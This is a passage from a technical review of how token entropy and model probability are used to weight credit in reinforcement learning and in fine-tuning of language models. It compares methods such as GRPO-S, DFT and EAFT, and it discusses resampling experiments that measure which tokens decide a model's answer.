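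The capped bonus therefore acts as a mild token weight. It favours uncertain positions on hard prompts and disfavours them on easy ones, but it still does not reward uncertainty itself. With $\alpha=0.4$ and one correct response in four, the cap applies to both correct and incorrect responses only where entropy exceeds about 2.2 nats, so most positions get a smaller adjustment or none.

HAPO, He and colleagues' training method, makes the entropy-dependent term follow the sign of the advantage. It strengthens both reinforcement and penalties where entropy is above average, so the terms do not cancel. With their settings, the adjustment is at most 10% of the advantage in either direction.

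Cheng and colleagues compared GRPO with and without their bonus, starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct and the percentage of problems solved at least once in $K$ attempts. $K$ was 256 for AIME, 128 for AMC and 16 for MATH500.

| Benchmark | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with bonus | $K$ attempts, GRPO | $K$ attempts, with bonus |
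|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| MATH500 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 74.0 |

The gains with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a learned value function, were somewhat larger on single attempts. With GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the bonus made almost no difference to single-attempt results. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in the $K$-attempt columns.

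Consistent with the derivation, removing the cap lowered the average score from 52.0 to 48.5, and the bonus then beat the baseline on only five of eight measures instead of all eight. The cap was active for 84% of tokens early in training and 38% at the end. An active cap sets the bonus to 50% of the advantage, yet the bonus averaged only 10.6% of the advantage at the start. Most of the capped tokens therefore probably had an advantage at or near zero, as happens when all responses to a prompt get the same reward. If all those responses are wrong, an uncapped bonus would reinforce them.

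Entropy can evidently end higher or lower with the bonus, depending on the rest of the training setup, whereas it should rise consistently if the bonus rewarded uncertainty. In the GRPO experiments of Cheng and colleagues, entropy ended slightly below the baseline. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the method for comparison, it ended with the highest entropy of any method they plotted.

### Entropy credited to the whole response

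GRPO-S, one of two methods that Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, propose, does reward uncertainty. It adds a bonus to the reward of a whole response, in proportion to its average token entropy $\hat H_i$. With $n$ correct responses in the group, a correct response gets

$$\hat r_i = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\frac{n\,\hat H_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat H_k}$$

where $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.1$. Suppose two correct responses have average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the rewards are 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 and 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15. (The paper's implementation uses geometric means, which would give 1.06 and 1.17.) Wrong responses get a larger penalty if they are confident. Two wrong responses with the same entropies would score −1.15 and −1.05.

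GRPO then gives the response's advantage to all of its tokens, including early ones that only led to the uncertain passages. A token that leads to uncertain text gets more credit whether or not the answer is correct. Detaching the entropy doesn't prevent this, because GRPO makes high-scoring responses more probable regardless of where the score comes from.

In these four rewards, success is worth 2.2 more than failure at either level of entropy, and the uncertain style earns 0.1 more than the confident one in either outcome. The policy would therefore score higher by adopting the uncertain style as long as accuracy fell by less than 0.1/2.2, or 4.5 percentage points. Doubling $\beta_2$ raises this limit to 8.3 points. This calculation assumes that the other responses in the group don't change. If every response became equally uncertain, all would get the same bonus, but each could still gain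 by being more uncertain than the others.

Normalisation can make the incentive much stronger. If a group consists only of the two correct responses, their rewards of 1.05 and 1.15 become advantages of −1 and +1. Training then penalises a correct answer at full strength for being confident. DAPO prevents this by discarding prompts for which every response is correct.

Tan and colleagues still report higher accuracy than DAPO. On AIME 2025, GRPO-S raised the average over 32 attempts from 13.3% to 18.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 21.7% to 25.1% for the 32-billion version. These are the best scores reached during training. When they increased $\beta_2$ from 0.1 to 0.2, performance clearly declined, though it stayed above DAPO's. The policy may have traded accuracy for uncertainty, but a larger bonus also adds noise to the comparison between responses, and the experiment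 doesn't separate the two effects. Their other method, GTPO, adds the bonus to each token's reward. Its basic form gives earlier tokens no credit for later uncertainty and also outperformed DAPO, so the gains don't depend on the incentive to become more uncertain.

#### Does detaching preserve the expected gradient?

Tan and colleagues argue that their methods leave the expected gradient approximately unchanged. For GRPO-S, the argument runs as follows:

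1. The bonuses redistribute reward among the correct responses, so the total is approximately conserved.
2. The mean reward is therefore approximately unchanged.
3. The expected advantage is therefore approximately unchanged.
4. Since the entropy is detached, the expected gradient is approximately unchanged too.

The last step doesn't follow. The mean advantage in a group is zero after normalisation whatever the rewards are, so conserving it doesn't constrain the gradient. The gradient depends on which responses have higher advantages. In the example above, the two correct responses have equal rewards under GRPO, and training reinforces both equally. GRPO-S has the same average reward up to a constant, but it reinforces the uncertain response more strongly.

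The argument also conflicts with the paper's explanation of its results. Tan and colleagues observed that entropy recovered during training and attributed this to "rewarding uncertainty on successful paths", but an unchanged expected gradient would contain no such reward.

#### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

An older family of methods rewards uncertainty on purpose. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the total entropy along the way, so that the policy keeps exploring and does not commit to one solution too early. The gradient of the entropy part has two components:

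$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u H_u\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u\nabla H_u\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(o_t\mid s_t)\sum_{u>t}H_u\Big]$$

The component with $\nabla H_u$ flattens the distribution at each position the policy reaches. The component with $\nabla\log\pi$ credits each token with the entropy that comes after it, which makes the policy more likely to reach positions where it will be uncertain. The simpler version of entropy regularisation common in language-model training uses only the first component, while GRPO-S uses only a form of the second.

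The full objective explicitly trades reward against entropy. For a single choice, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.2$, it picks a method that succeeds 90% of the time over one that succeeds 10% of the time with 98% probability, and it picks between two equally good wordings with equal probability. High entropy in such a policy therefore marks choices that make little difference. Entropy weighting is based on the assumption that high entropy marks choices that matter, so combining the two could direct credit to the wrong positions.

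Cheng and colleagues compared entropy regularisation with their detached bonus. Regularisation produced a sharp spike in entropy during training, but the bonus didn't. Regularisation had lower single-attempt accuracy than the bonus on three benchmarks and higher accuracy on AIME 2024, at 16.0% against 12.6%.

In GRPO-S, entropy is a small part of the reward. Using the policy's confidence as the entire reward creates a much stronger incentive in the opposite direction, toward lower entropy, and can lead to collapse.

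### Loops from one update to the next

Even when a credit method gives the policy no incentive to change its uncertainty for the sake of credit, training still changes the uncertainty that the method will use later. If a policy starts evenly split between an approach that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time, training favours the better approach, and the split eventually reaches 99/1. By then, a weight proportional to entropy has fallen by a factor of twelve, which is reasonable because there is little left to learn from that choice.

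The confidently mistaken policy, with 0.99 on the worse method, gets the same small weight but has almost everything left to learn. In a calculation with average updates, raising the better method's probability from 1% to 50% takes almost seven times as long with an entropy weight as with uniform weights, if both give an even choice a weight of 1. With the entropy weight, the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 70% of the time, compared with about half under uniform weights. As the policy becomes less sure of its mistake, the weight grows and the correction speeds up.

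This feedback loop gives the policy no incentive to stay confident in its mistake. Doing so doesn't raise its score, and no term in the update favours confidence. The mistake persists because the update is small. Cheng and colleagues describe the benign side of the loop as self-regulating. As their policies became more confident, the average bonus fell from 10.6% of the advantage to 3.2%.

Reinforcing a successful choice can raise the policy's entropy. If the policy chooses between two methods with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and it draws the 1% method and succeeds, the update moves the probabilities closer to 50/50. *STARE* (2026) builds on this by giving extra weight to surprising tokens in successful responses. According to its analysis, when the entropy changes across a batch nearly cancel, a moderate extra weight is usually enough to turn a net fall in entropy into a rise.

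EAPO is meant to weaken confident mistakes by penalising confident tokens more in failed responses, but its average effect is smaller than one might expect. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and a fifth of the tokens in each are at the top of the entropy scale and the rest at the bottom. By the derivation for detached weights, EAPO multiplies the average update by 1.40 at uncertain positions and by 0.90 at confident ones, so it still corrects confident mistakes more slowly than uniform weights would. Most failures lower the probability of the confident token, but occasionally the policy draws the alternative and also fails. The much larger push against that rare token cancels the gain on average. Such draws may never occur in a short training run, so EAPO could work better in practice.

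### Learners that influence their own training signal

A feedback loop could still create a hidden incentive to stay uncertain. A policy that stayed uncertain about its important choices might get larger updates on them later and end up more accurate. No single update rewards this, because each one depends only on the current batch. Krueger and colleagues test experimentally whether such a short-sighted learner can still pick up a long-term incentive.

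In one test, an agent repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agent trains only on the immediate reward, so it should always refuse, and a simple policy-gradient learner did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same, but the outer loop selected agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

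Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the same test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it usually cooperated just after it had already cooperated, and cooperation appeared to bring more reward than it did.

Both mechanisms have counterparts in training language models. An outer loop exists wherever developers run several training configurations and continue from the best checkpoint. Selecting on accuracy can favour useful patterns of uncertainty, which is harmless, but selecting on a score that includes an entropy bonus strengthens the incentive to be uncertain. The Q-learning result resembles the problem with EAPO's normalisation, where a token gets extra credit because it tends to precede confident text. In both cases, a correlation exposes the learner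 to an incentive that it was not supposed to follow.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a more direct form of influence, in which an agent learns what its reward is while trying to maximise it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with, and uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment.

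Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. A career in banking is worth 10 and one in medicine is worth 1. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child effectively picks the reward by picking a parent. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either career, the child still asks her, because that yields 9 rather than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce such a sacrifice after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

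A checker that compares answers with a reference is uninfluenceable in this sense. If token weights are detached, the checker is still the only source of reward, so the policy can change how fast it learns at each position but not what counts as success. In GRPO-S, part of the score comes from the policy's own distribution, so the same text can earn a different reward after an update. The theorems apply only loosely here, because they describe an agent that knows how its reward is determined and plans optimally. Reinforcement learning on language models takes small steps toward behavior that was recently rewarded, and may never find the best way to exploit the reward.

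As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. The equivalent for an entropy bonus would be to measure entropy with a frozen copy of the model. The policy being trained could then no longer change the score of a given text by changing its own uncertainty. It could still score higher by writing text on which the frozen copy has high entropy, so the bonus would continue to reward something other than correct answers.

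## Supervised losses weighted by a model's own uncertainty

The best-understood self-referential incentive comes from regression. Suppose a network predicts a number, such as the distance to the surface shown in each pixel of a photograph, together with a variance that indicates how far off the number may be. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, train such networks with the loss

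$$L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction, $\sigma^2$ the predicted variance and $y$ the correct value. The data contain no labels for the variance, so the network learns it from this loss alone. A high variance shrinks the first term and so excuses a large error, while the second term charges for the excuse. Without the second term, the network could bring its loss to zero by predicting infinite variance everywhere, however bad its predictions were.

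With the log-variance penalty, the loss for a point is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error. If the network misses a value by 3, the loss is 4.5 with a variance of 1, 1.6 with a variance of 9, and 2.35 with a variance of 100. Kendall and Gal regard the option to predict a higher variance as an advantage, because it reduces the influence of mislabelled points on the network. They report improvements of 1–3% over networks trained without this loss.

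### Why the log term does not solve the whole problem

Each data point pulls on the prediction with a strength equal to its error divided by the predicted variance. Once the variance has settled at the squared error, that strength is one over the error, so a point missed by 3 pulls with a strength of 0.33 and a point missed by 0.1 with a strength of 10. Under ordinary squared error, the strengths would be 3 and 0.1. Giving less weight to large errors makes sense if they are noise, but patterns the network hasn't learned yet also produce large errors.

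Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show how severe this problem can be in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network on a sine wave with almost no noise. It fitted the curve within 100,000 updates using squared error, but still had not done so after 10 million using the loss above. With that loss, the network first learned roughly the best straight line and treated the remaining error as noise. It then began to fit one part of the curve, where the predicted variance shrank and the points gained influence on training, and neglected the rest. By the end, the neglected points had about a hundredth of the influence they would have had under uniform weighting.

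The failure occurs because the updates that would correct the bad predictions are too small. The loss does not reward remaining uncertain, since the true curve still minimises it. In a second task, predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, the network also assigned high variance to a fraction of the data. Those points were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions.

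Seitzer and colleagues propose a remedy called β-NLL, which multiplies the whole loss by a power of the variance, $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treated as a constant when computing gradients. The pull on the predicted mean becomes the error divided by $\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. The table shows the pulls once the variance matches the squared error, along with the test error on the sliding task.

| Loss | Pull of a point missed by 3 | Pull of a point missed by 0.1 | Error on the sliding task |
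|---|---|---|---|
| Original, β = 0 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.0192 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0064 |
| β = 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0074 |
| Squared error | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0068 |

The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss at β = 1 would be $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\log\sigma^2+\frac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2$, and the variance that minimizes it would be $1/e$, about 0.37, for every point, regardless of the error.

β-NLL mostly repairs damage that the variance did in the first place. On twelve standard regression datasets, squared error was the most accurate loss or statistically tied with it on all twelve, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the original loss. The reason to use β-NLL is that it also estimates the uncertainty.

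*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite ways in which very flexible networks can fail. If a network fits even one training point exactly, it can lower its loss without limit by shrinking the variance there towards zero. With a slight penalty on the complexity of its predictions, it can instead predict a constant and treat all variation as noise. Useful fits lie between these extremes, and the network shifts abruptly between these kinds of fit as the strength of the penalties changes.

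Wong-Toi and colleagues tuned the penalties on the prediction and the variance together and compared their method with β-NLL. On a dataset of concrete strengths, their squared error was 0.11, while β-NLL's was 15.0 and varied enormously between runs. On a power-plant dataset, β-NLL did slightly better, with 0.03 against 0.04. Reweighting the loss is evidently not always enough on its own to make these networks stable.

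### Weighting by the probability of the target token

Work in 2025 and 2026 applied similar weights to the supervised fine-tuning of language models. A language model has no separate variance output. Its next-token distribution is both the prediction and the measure of uncertainty, so any update to one changes the other.

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced, multiplies the loss on each target token by the probability $p_t$ that the model gives it:

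$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, so no gradient flows through the weight. The weight is meant to stop improbable tokens from dominating training. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the target token's logit up in proportion to $1-p_t$, which is 0.99 for a token with 1% probability and 0.5 for one with 50%. DFT multiplies this by $p_t$, so the push is proportional to $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.0099 and 0.25 for the same tokens.

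*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same effect by treating each DFT update as a step toward a target probability of $2p_t-p_t^2$. A token the model gives a probability of 50% has a target of 75%, but a token at 1% has a target of about 2%. As in the Gaussian loss, the examples the model predicts worst have little influence.

Despite the stop-gradient, DFT also rewards confidence. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, its update is the same as for the loss $-p$, so training maximises the average probability of the target token. Suppose some text is followed by "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies gives the target an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that gives "so" a probability of 1 averages 0.6. DFT therefore favours the second model, although the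 ordinary loss would favour the first. This happens because DFT's weight depends on which token comes next in the data. A detached weight that depends only on the preceding text doesn't have this effect.

In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same result by following the weights from one round of training to the next. If each round minimises the weighted loss completely, a token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the data. Over many rounds, the probability of the most frequent token approaches 100%. If "so" and "thus" start out equally likely, "so" reaches 98% after ten rounds.

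Their measurements agree with the proof. DFT rapidly reduced entropy and moved the model much further from its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning did. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the average single-attempt score on five math benchmarks from 33.7 to 35.9, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 61.1% to 49.8%.

Removing the stop-gradient would cause a different problem, because training would then make any target with probability below $1/e$, about 37%, even less likely. The loss $-p\log p$ is zero both when the model is certain of the target and when it gives the target no probability, and its gradient contains the factor $1+\log p$, which changes sign at $p=1/e$. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this factor to DFT, but it belongs to the version without the stop-gradient. *Aligning LLMs with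 Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the form with the stop-gradient, as the original paper does.

The benefits of DFT depend on what the model already knows. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.3 to 23.6, and DFT raised it to 37.2. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing beliefs, which is a disadvantage when the data contain facts the model doesn't know.

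### Weighting by entropy

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), from Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, uses the uncertainty of the whole distribution:

$$L_{\text{EAFT}}=-\sum_t \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\log 20}\,\log p_t$$

The weight is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, scaled to between 0 and 1. The method is meant to protect the model from what Diao and colleagues call confident conflicts, where the model strongly favours one token and the training text contains another. Ordinary fine-tuning makes its largest updates at these positions, which can overwrite general abilities.

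EAFT gives these positions little weight, but not all recent methods do. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) combines the target's probability, its rank and the entropy in a weight that rises when the target is less likely than expected from its context. The table compares the weights for a choice between two tokens.

| Probability of the target | Ordinary | DFT | EAFT | *Probability-Entropy Calibration* |
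|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6.2 |

EAFT treats the first and last rows alike, because entropy is the same whether the confident prediction is right or wrong. DFT suppresses the row where the confident prediction is wrong, while *Probability-Entropy Calibration* amplifies it.

If EAFT's weight is detached, it depends only on the preceding text, and the best distribution at each position is still the one in the data. If the weight isn't detached, the model can reduce its loss by becoming confident in the wrong token. In the two-token choice, lowering the target's probability from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1% would reduce the loss from 0.25 to 0.09 and then to 0.02. Without a penalty for low entropy, the model can avoid the loss from any error by driving entropy to zero, just as the regression model could by predicting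 infinite variance.

The published EAFT formula has no stop-gradient. The table of weighting rules in *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) also shows none for EAFT, though it shows one for DFT. However, Diao and colleagues found that the unweighted loss on low-entropy tokens stayed stable during training. Without a stop-gradient on the weight, that loss would be expected to rise, so the implementation probably has one.

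In their experiments, EAFT reduced forgetting compared with ordinary fine-tuning but did not improve learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics solutions written by a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered its average on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5. With EAFT, the scores were 69.3 and 80.1. DFT scored only 63.5 on mathematics, perhaps because the model was already well trained.

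A cruder variant dropped the least uncertain 15% of tokens and scored only 65.6 on mathematics, so at least some of the confident tokens were useful for training. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is confidently wrong, EAFT will preserve the error.

### Weights from a frozen model

Computing the loss weights with a frozen copy of the model keeps them from changing during training. The earlier argument for measuring an entropy bonus this way was theoretical, but fine-tuning provides a direct test. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, using either the model in training or its frozen original to choose which half of the tokens to keep.

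| Tokens kept | Accuracy, model in training selects | Accuracy, frozen model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain half | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Least uncertain half | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Most probable half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Least probable half | 33.8 | 35.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.4, and ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens scored 33.4. Uncertain tokens were more useful than confident ones, but using the model in training to select them was worse than training on all tokens. Selecting with the frozen model gave better results under every rule. These selection rules pass no gradient to the entropy or probability, so a stop-gradient could not have produced the improvement.

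Wang, Salzmann and colleagues traced the problem under DFT by sorting tokens by initial probability. Training pushed the favoured tokens' probabilities close to 1 and the least favoured tokens' close to 0. Fine-tuning the reference model on as few as 2,000 examples before freezing it also made it noticeably worse than the original. Fixed weights are therefore not enough if earlier training has distorted them.

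The same experiments give less support to the idea that the weights identify the right tokens. Accuracy was almost the same whether training emphasized probable tokens or improbable ones. Multiplying every token's loss by its frozen probability gave an accuracy of 35.8, and training only on the least probable half gave 35.7.

Freezing the weights stops the model from becoming ever more confident, but it also creates a permanent bias that can preserve the model's initial mistakes. According to Hu and colleagues, training with frozen weights leads to a distribution proportional to the data frequency times the frozen probability. If "so" appears 60% of the time in the data but the frozen model gave it 1%, the trained model should end at about 1.5%. Under the idealised DFT calculation, "so" would overtake "thus", but only after twelve rounds.

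Hu and colleagues try to improve the loss weights computed by a frozen model by showing that model the correct final answer. The model's probability for a token is then its original probability multiplied by He and colleagues' hindsight ratio, with the correct answer as the outcome. This assumes that adding the answer to the prompt is equivalent to mathematically conditioning on it, which need not be true of a language model.

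In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, freezing this answer-aware model raised the average single-attempt score from 29.8 to 32.9. Making the model answer-aware had a less consistent effect. Compared with using ordinary frozen probabilities, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.7 to 42.7 but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 48.6 to 47.8.

### Uncertainty and disagreement in distillation

In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model provides a next-token distribution at every position. The loss measures the divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions, so it can show which of the student's confident predictions are wrong.

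*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) trained students on a subset of tokens, sampled with probability proportional to the student's entropy. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Teacher and student | All tokens | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

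Training on half of the tokens was enough for all three students, and two of them improved. Keeping fewer tokens clearly hurt only the Qwen3 student. Xu and colleagues attribute such declines to leaving out tokens where the student is confident and the teacher disagrees, which make up 3–15% of all tokens. Any score that rises with entropy and is zero at zero entropy will give these tokens almost no weight.

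One experiment restricted training to tokens that combined low entropy with high disagreement. Using fewer than 10% of all tokens, the Qwen3 student scored 76.1, compared with 70.8 when a similar number were chosen by entropy. The Llama student did worse with this method than with entropy selection, scoring 70.4 compared with 72.5. In a travel-planning task, where one confident mistake can ruin a plan, training on 20% of tokens chosen this way scored 12.6, compared with 11.7 for all tokens and 11.6 for entropy selection. Confident errors can therefore provide a lot of useful signal, but how much depends on the models and the task.

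Xu and colleagues then combined the two measures. They scaled entropy $h$ and disagreement $\delta$ to between 0 and 1 and gave each token the score $1-(1-h)(1-\delta)$, which is high if either measure is high. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of tokens raised the Qwen3 student's score from 74.1 to 77.6. The comparison also switched from drawing tokens at random to ranking them strictly, so the new token score may not account for the whole gain.

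This kind of selection does not reward the student for becoming more or less certain. At any position, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including the teacher's uncertainty. Selection only affects how often the student trains at that position.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Entropy weights in reinforcement learning usually lack a counterpart to the log term in the Gaussian loss, which penalizes high predicted variance. Detached weights that depend only on the preceding text don't need such a penalty, but in GRPO-S only the risk of losing accuracy counters the model's incentive to raise its entropy. Adding a penalty would not stop confident mistakes from being underweighted, because the Gaussian loss has exactly the right penalty and still underweights the points it fits worst.

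DFT's update equals the average reinforcement learning update, without a baseline or normalisation, on a task whose answer is a single token and whose reward is 1 for matching the reference. The policy samples the correct token with probability $p$, and each success raises that token's log-probability, so the average update is $p\,\nabla\log p$. Reinforcement learning therefore already favours answers to which the model assigns high probability, which is the preference DFT adds to fine-tuning. DFT's poor result on factual questions suggests that reinforcement learning may also do poorly on tasks where the policy rarely finds the right answer. Reinforcement learning has a further disadvantage on these tasks, because the policy has to sample the correct token before it can learn from it, while fine-tuning shows the model that token every time.

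EAFT's main benefit, protection from confident conflicts, is less likely to carry over to a policy trained on its own responses. Diao and colleagues found that these conflicts were common in text from outside the model but scarce in responses it had sampled itself. The few that do occur may be the samples that could correct a confident mistake. Distillation can find such mistakes through the teacher's disagreement at each token, but a verifiable reward shows only whether the final answer was right.

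## Resampling tests of whether uncertain tokens decide the answer

Researchers can estimate the effect of a single token with a checker that marks only final answers, if they run it on enough continuations. They cut a response at some position, let the policy finish it many times from there, and calculate the fraction of correct answers. This fraction estimates $V_t$, the chance of success given the text so far. They can also force several different next tokens and sample continuations after each one to estimate $Q$ for each token. The spread between these estimates gives the forking value.

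Resampling is the closest thing to a direct measurement of credit. A token's credit depends on how the policy would have continued with and without it, and resampling shows both. But the estimates are noisy. If one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, each needs about 800 continuations for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Noise also biases the naive estimate upwards. If two interchangeable wordings both lead to a correct answer half the time, the true forking value is zero. But with eight continuations of each, the estimated success rates will usually differ by chance, and their variance will average 0.016. That is four times the average forking value that Zhao and colleagues measured at the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens in correct responses. They remove the bias by estimating the square of a success rate from the share of pairs of different continuations that both succeed.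 The estimate for a single position can then be negative, but the errors cancel in averages over many positions.

Their more precise measurement covered about 16 positions in each of 800 responses, or roughly 2% of the tokens. It took 3.58 million continuations totaling 2.97 billion generated tokens, slightly more than their entire DAPO run trained on. Measuring every token this precisely in the 2,048 responses of a single training step would take over a hundred times as many continuations. Resampling at this precision can therefore test signals that take little compute, such as entropy, but cannot replace them in routine training.

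### Restarting from confident and uncertain passages

Yeo and colleagues used the simpler form of the method, which restarts a response without forcing any particular token. For each of two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, they chose 20 competition problems that the model solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts. They randomly picked two correct and two wrong responses to each problem. Within the middle 60% of each response, they compared pairs of 32-token windows that started fairly close together and selected the pair whose average entropy differed most. They then sampled 64 continuations from the text before each of these two windows.

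| Model and original response | Success from confident window | Success from uncertain window | Matching tokens, confident | Matching tokens, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correct | 57.8% | 39.0% | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| 4B, wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% | 27.8 | 7.3 |
| 8B, correct | 62.5% | 41.8% | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| 8B, wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% | 30.2 | 6.9 |

The last two columns show the average number of tokens, out of 32, that two continuations shared before they first differed. The model reproduced nearly the whole passage word for word when it started from a confident window. Continuations from an uncertain window usually diverged within a few words and were less likely to reach the original outcome.

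Position in the response doesn't explain the gap. An earlier restart leaves more of the solution open, and in the 4B model the uncertain windows did start earlier on average than the confident ones (47% of the way through, against 54%). But in the 8B model they started very slightly later, and the gap was at least as large.

The experiment shows that the original outcome was less settled before uncertain windows, but not that the tokens in those windows settled it. Each figure is the success rate at one point, whereas a window's contribution is the change in success rate from its start to its end. Measuring that change would require a second set of continuations from the text after the window. The policy had a 39% chance of success before the uncertain windows in correct responses from the 4B model. That chance might have risen to 80% by the end of those windows, or stayed at 39% until a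 calculation several paragraphs later.

On average, the forking values after a given point sum to $V_t(1-V_t)$. If the average success rates applied to every response, this sum in the 4B model's correct responses would be 0.244 before confident windows and 0.238 before uncertain ones. By this measure, about as much was still undecided before the confident windows as before the uncertain ones. In wrong responses, the sum was about twice as large before uncertain windows (0.136) as before confident ones (0.065).

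The low success rates in wrong responses are similarly ambiguous. A 7% success rate before a confident window may mean that the window contains a mistake the model keeps repeating, or that an earlier mistake has already ruined the solution. Yeo and colleagues also compared word frequencies in 2,376 responses. In wrong responses, the most confident tokens included a disproportionate number of conclusion markers such as "finally" and "confirm", which probably come after the error.

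A follow-up test gives some evidence that the confident windows themselves matter. Yeo and colleagues sampled new failed responses and inserted a cue such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" at the start of the confident windows. The success rate rose from 15.9% to 25.8% for the 4B model and from 10.5% to 17.4% for the 8B model, so the models could still reach a correct answer from these points if something stopped them from repeating themselves. Yeo and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same cue at uncertain windows, where it might have helped just as much.

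The new sample also shows how noisy the original figures are. Without the cue, the 4B model recovered from confident windows 15.9% of the time, more than double the 7.0% in the first sample and close to that sample's 16.3% for uncertain windows. The 8B model's recovery rate also rose, from 3.2% to 10.5%, but stayed below the 15.9% for uncertain windows. Each figure in the first sample comes from only 40 responses, and more continuations per response would not make up for having so few.

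### Where the forking value lies

Zhao and colleagues forced different next tokens, so their results are more direct evidence about individual token choices. Their first measurement used 294 correct and 672 wrong responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. At 24 positions in each response, they tried the token the model had sampled and its three most likely alternatives, generating eight continuations from each. They ranked each response's tokens by entropy. The most uncertain 20% held 68% of the forking value in correct responses and 63% in wrong ones, compared with 20% if the value were spread evenly.

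The four branches covered only about half to two thirds of the probability at the most uncertain positions. The second, more precise measurement added random draws from the remaining tokens and used 48 continuations per branch. It put the shares of the top 20% at 62% and 82%. Its averages for each range of ranks imply the following breakdown:

| Tokens, from most to least uncertain | Share of tokens | Share of forking value, correct | Share of forking value, wrong |
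|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.25% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.25–2.5% | 2.25% | 18% | 22% |
| 2.5–20% | 17.5% | 38% | 52% |
| 20–40% | 20% | 33% | 18% |
| 40–100% | 60% | 4% | about 0% |

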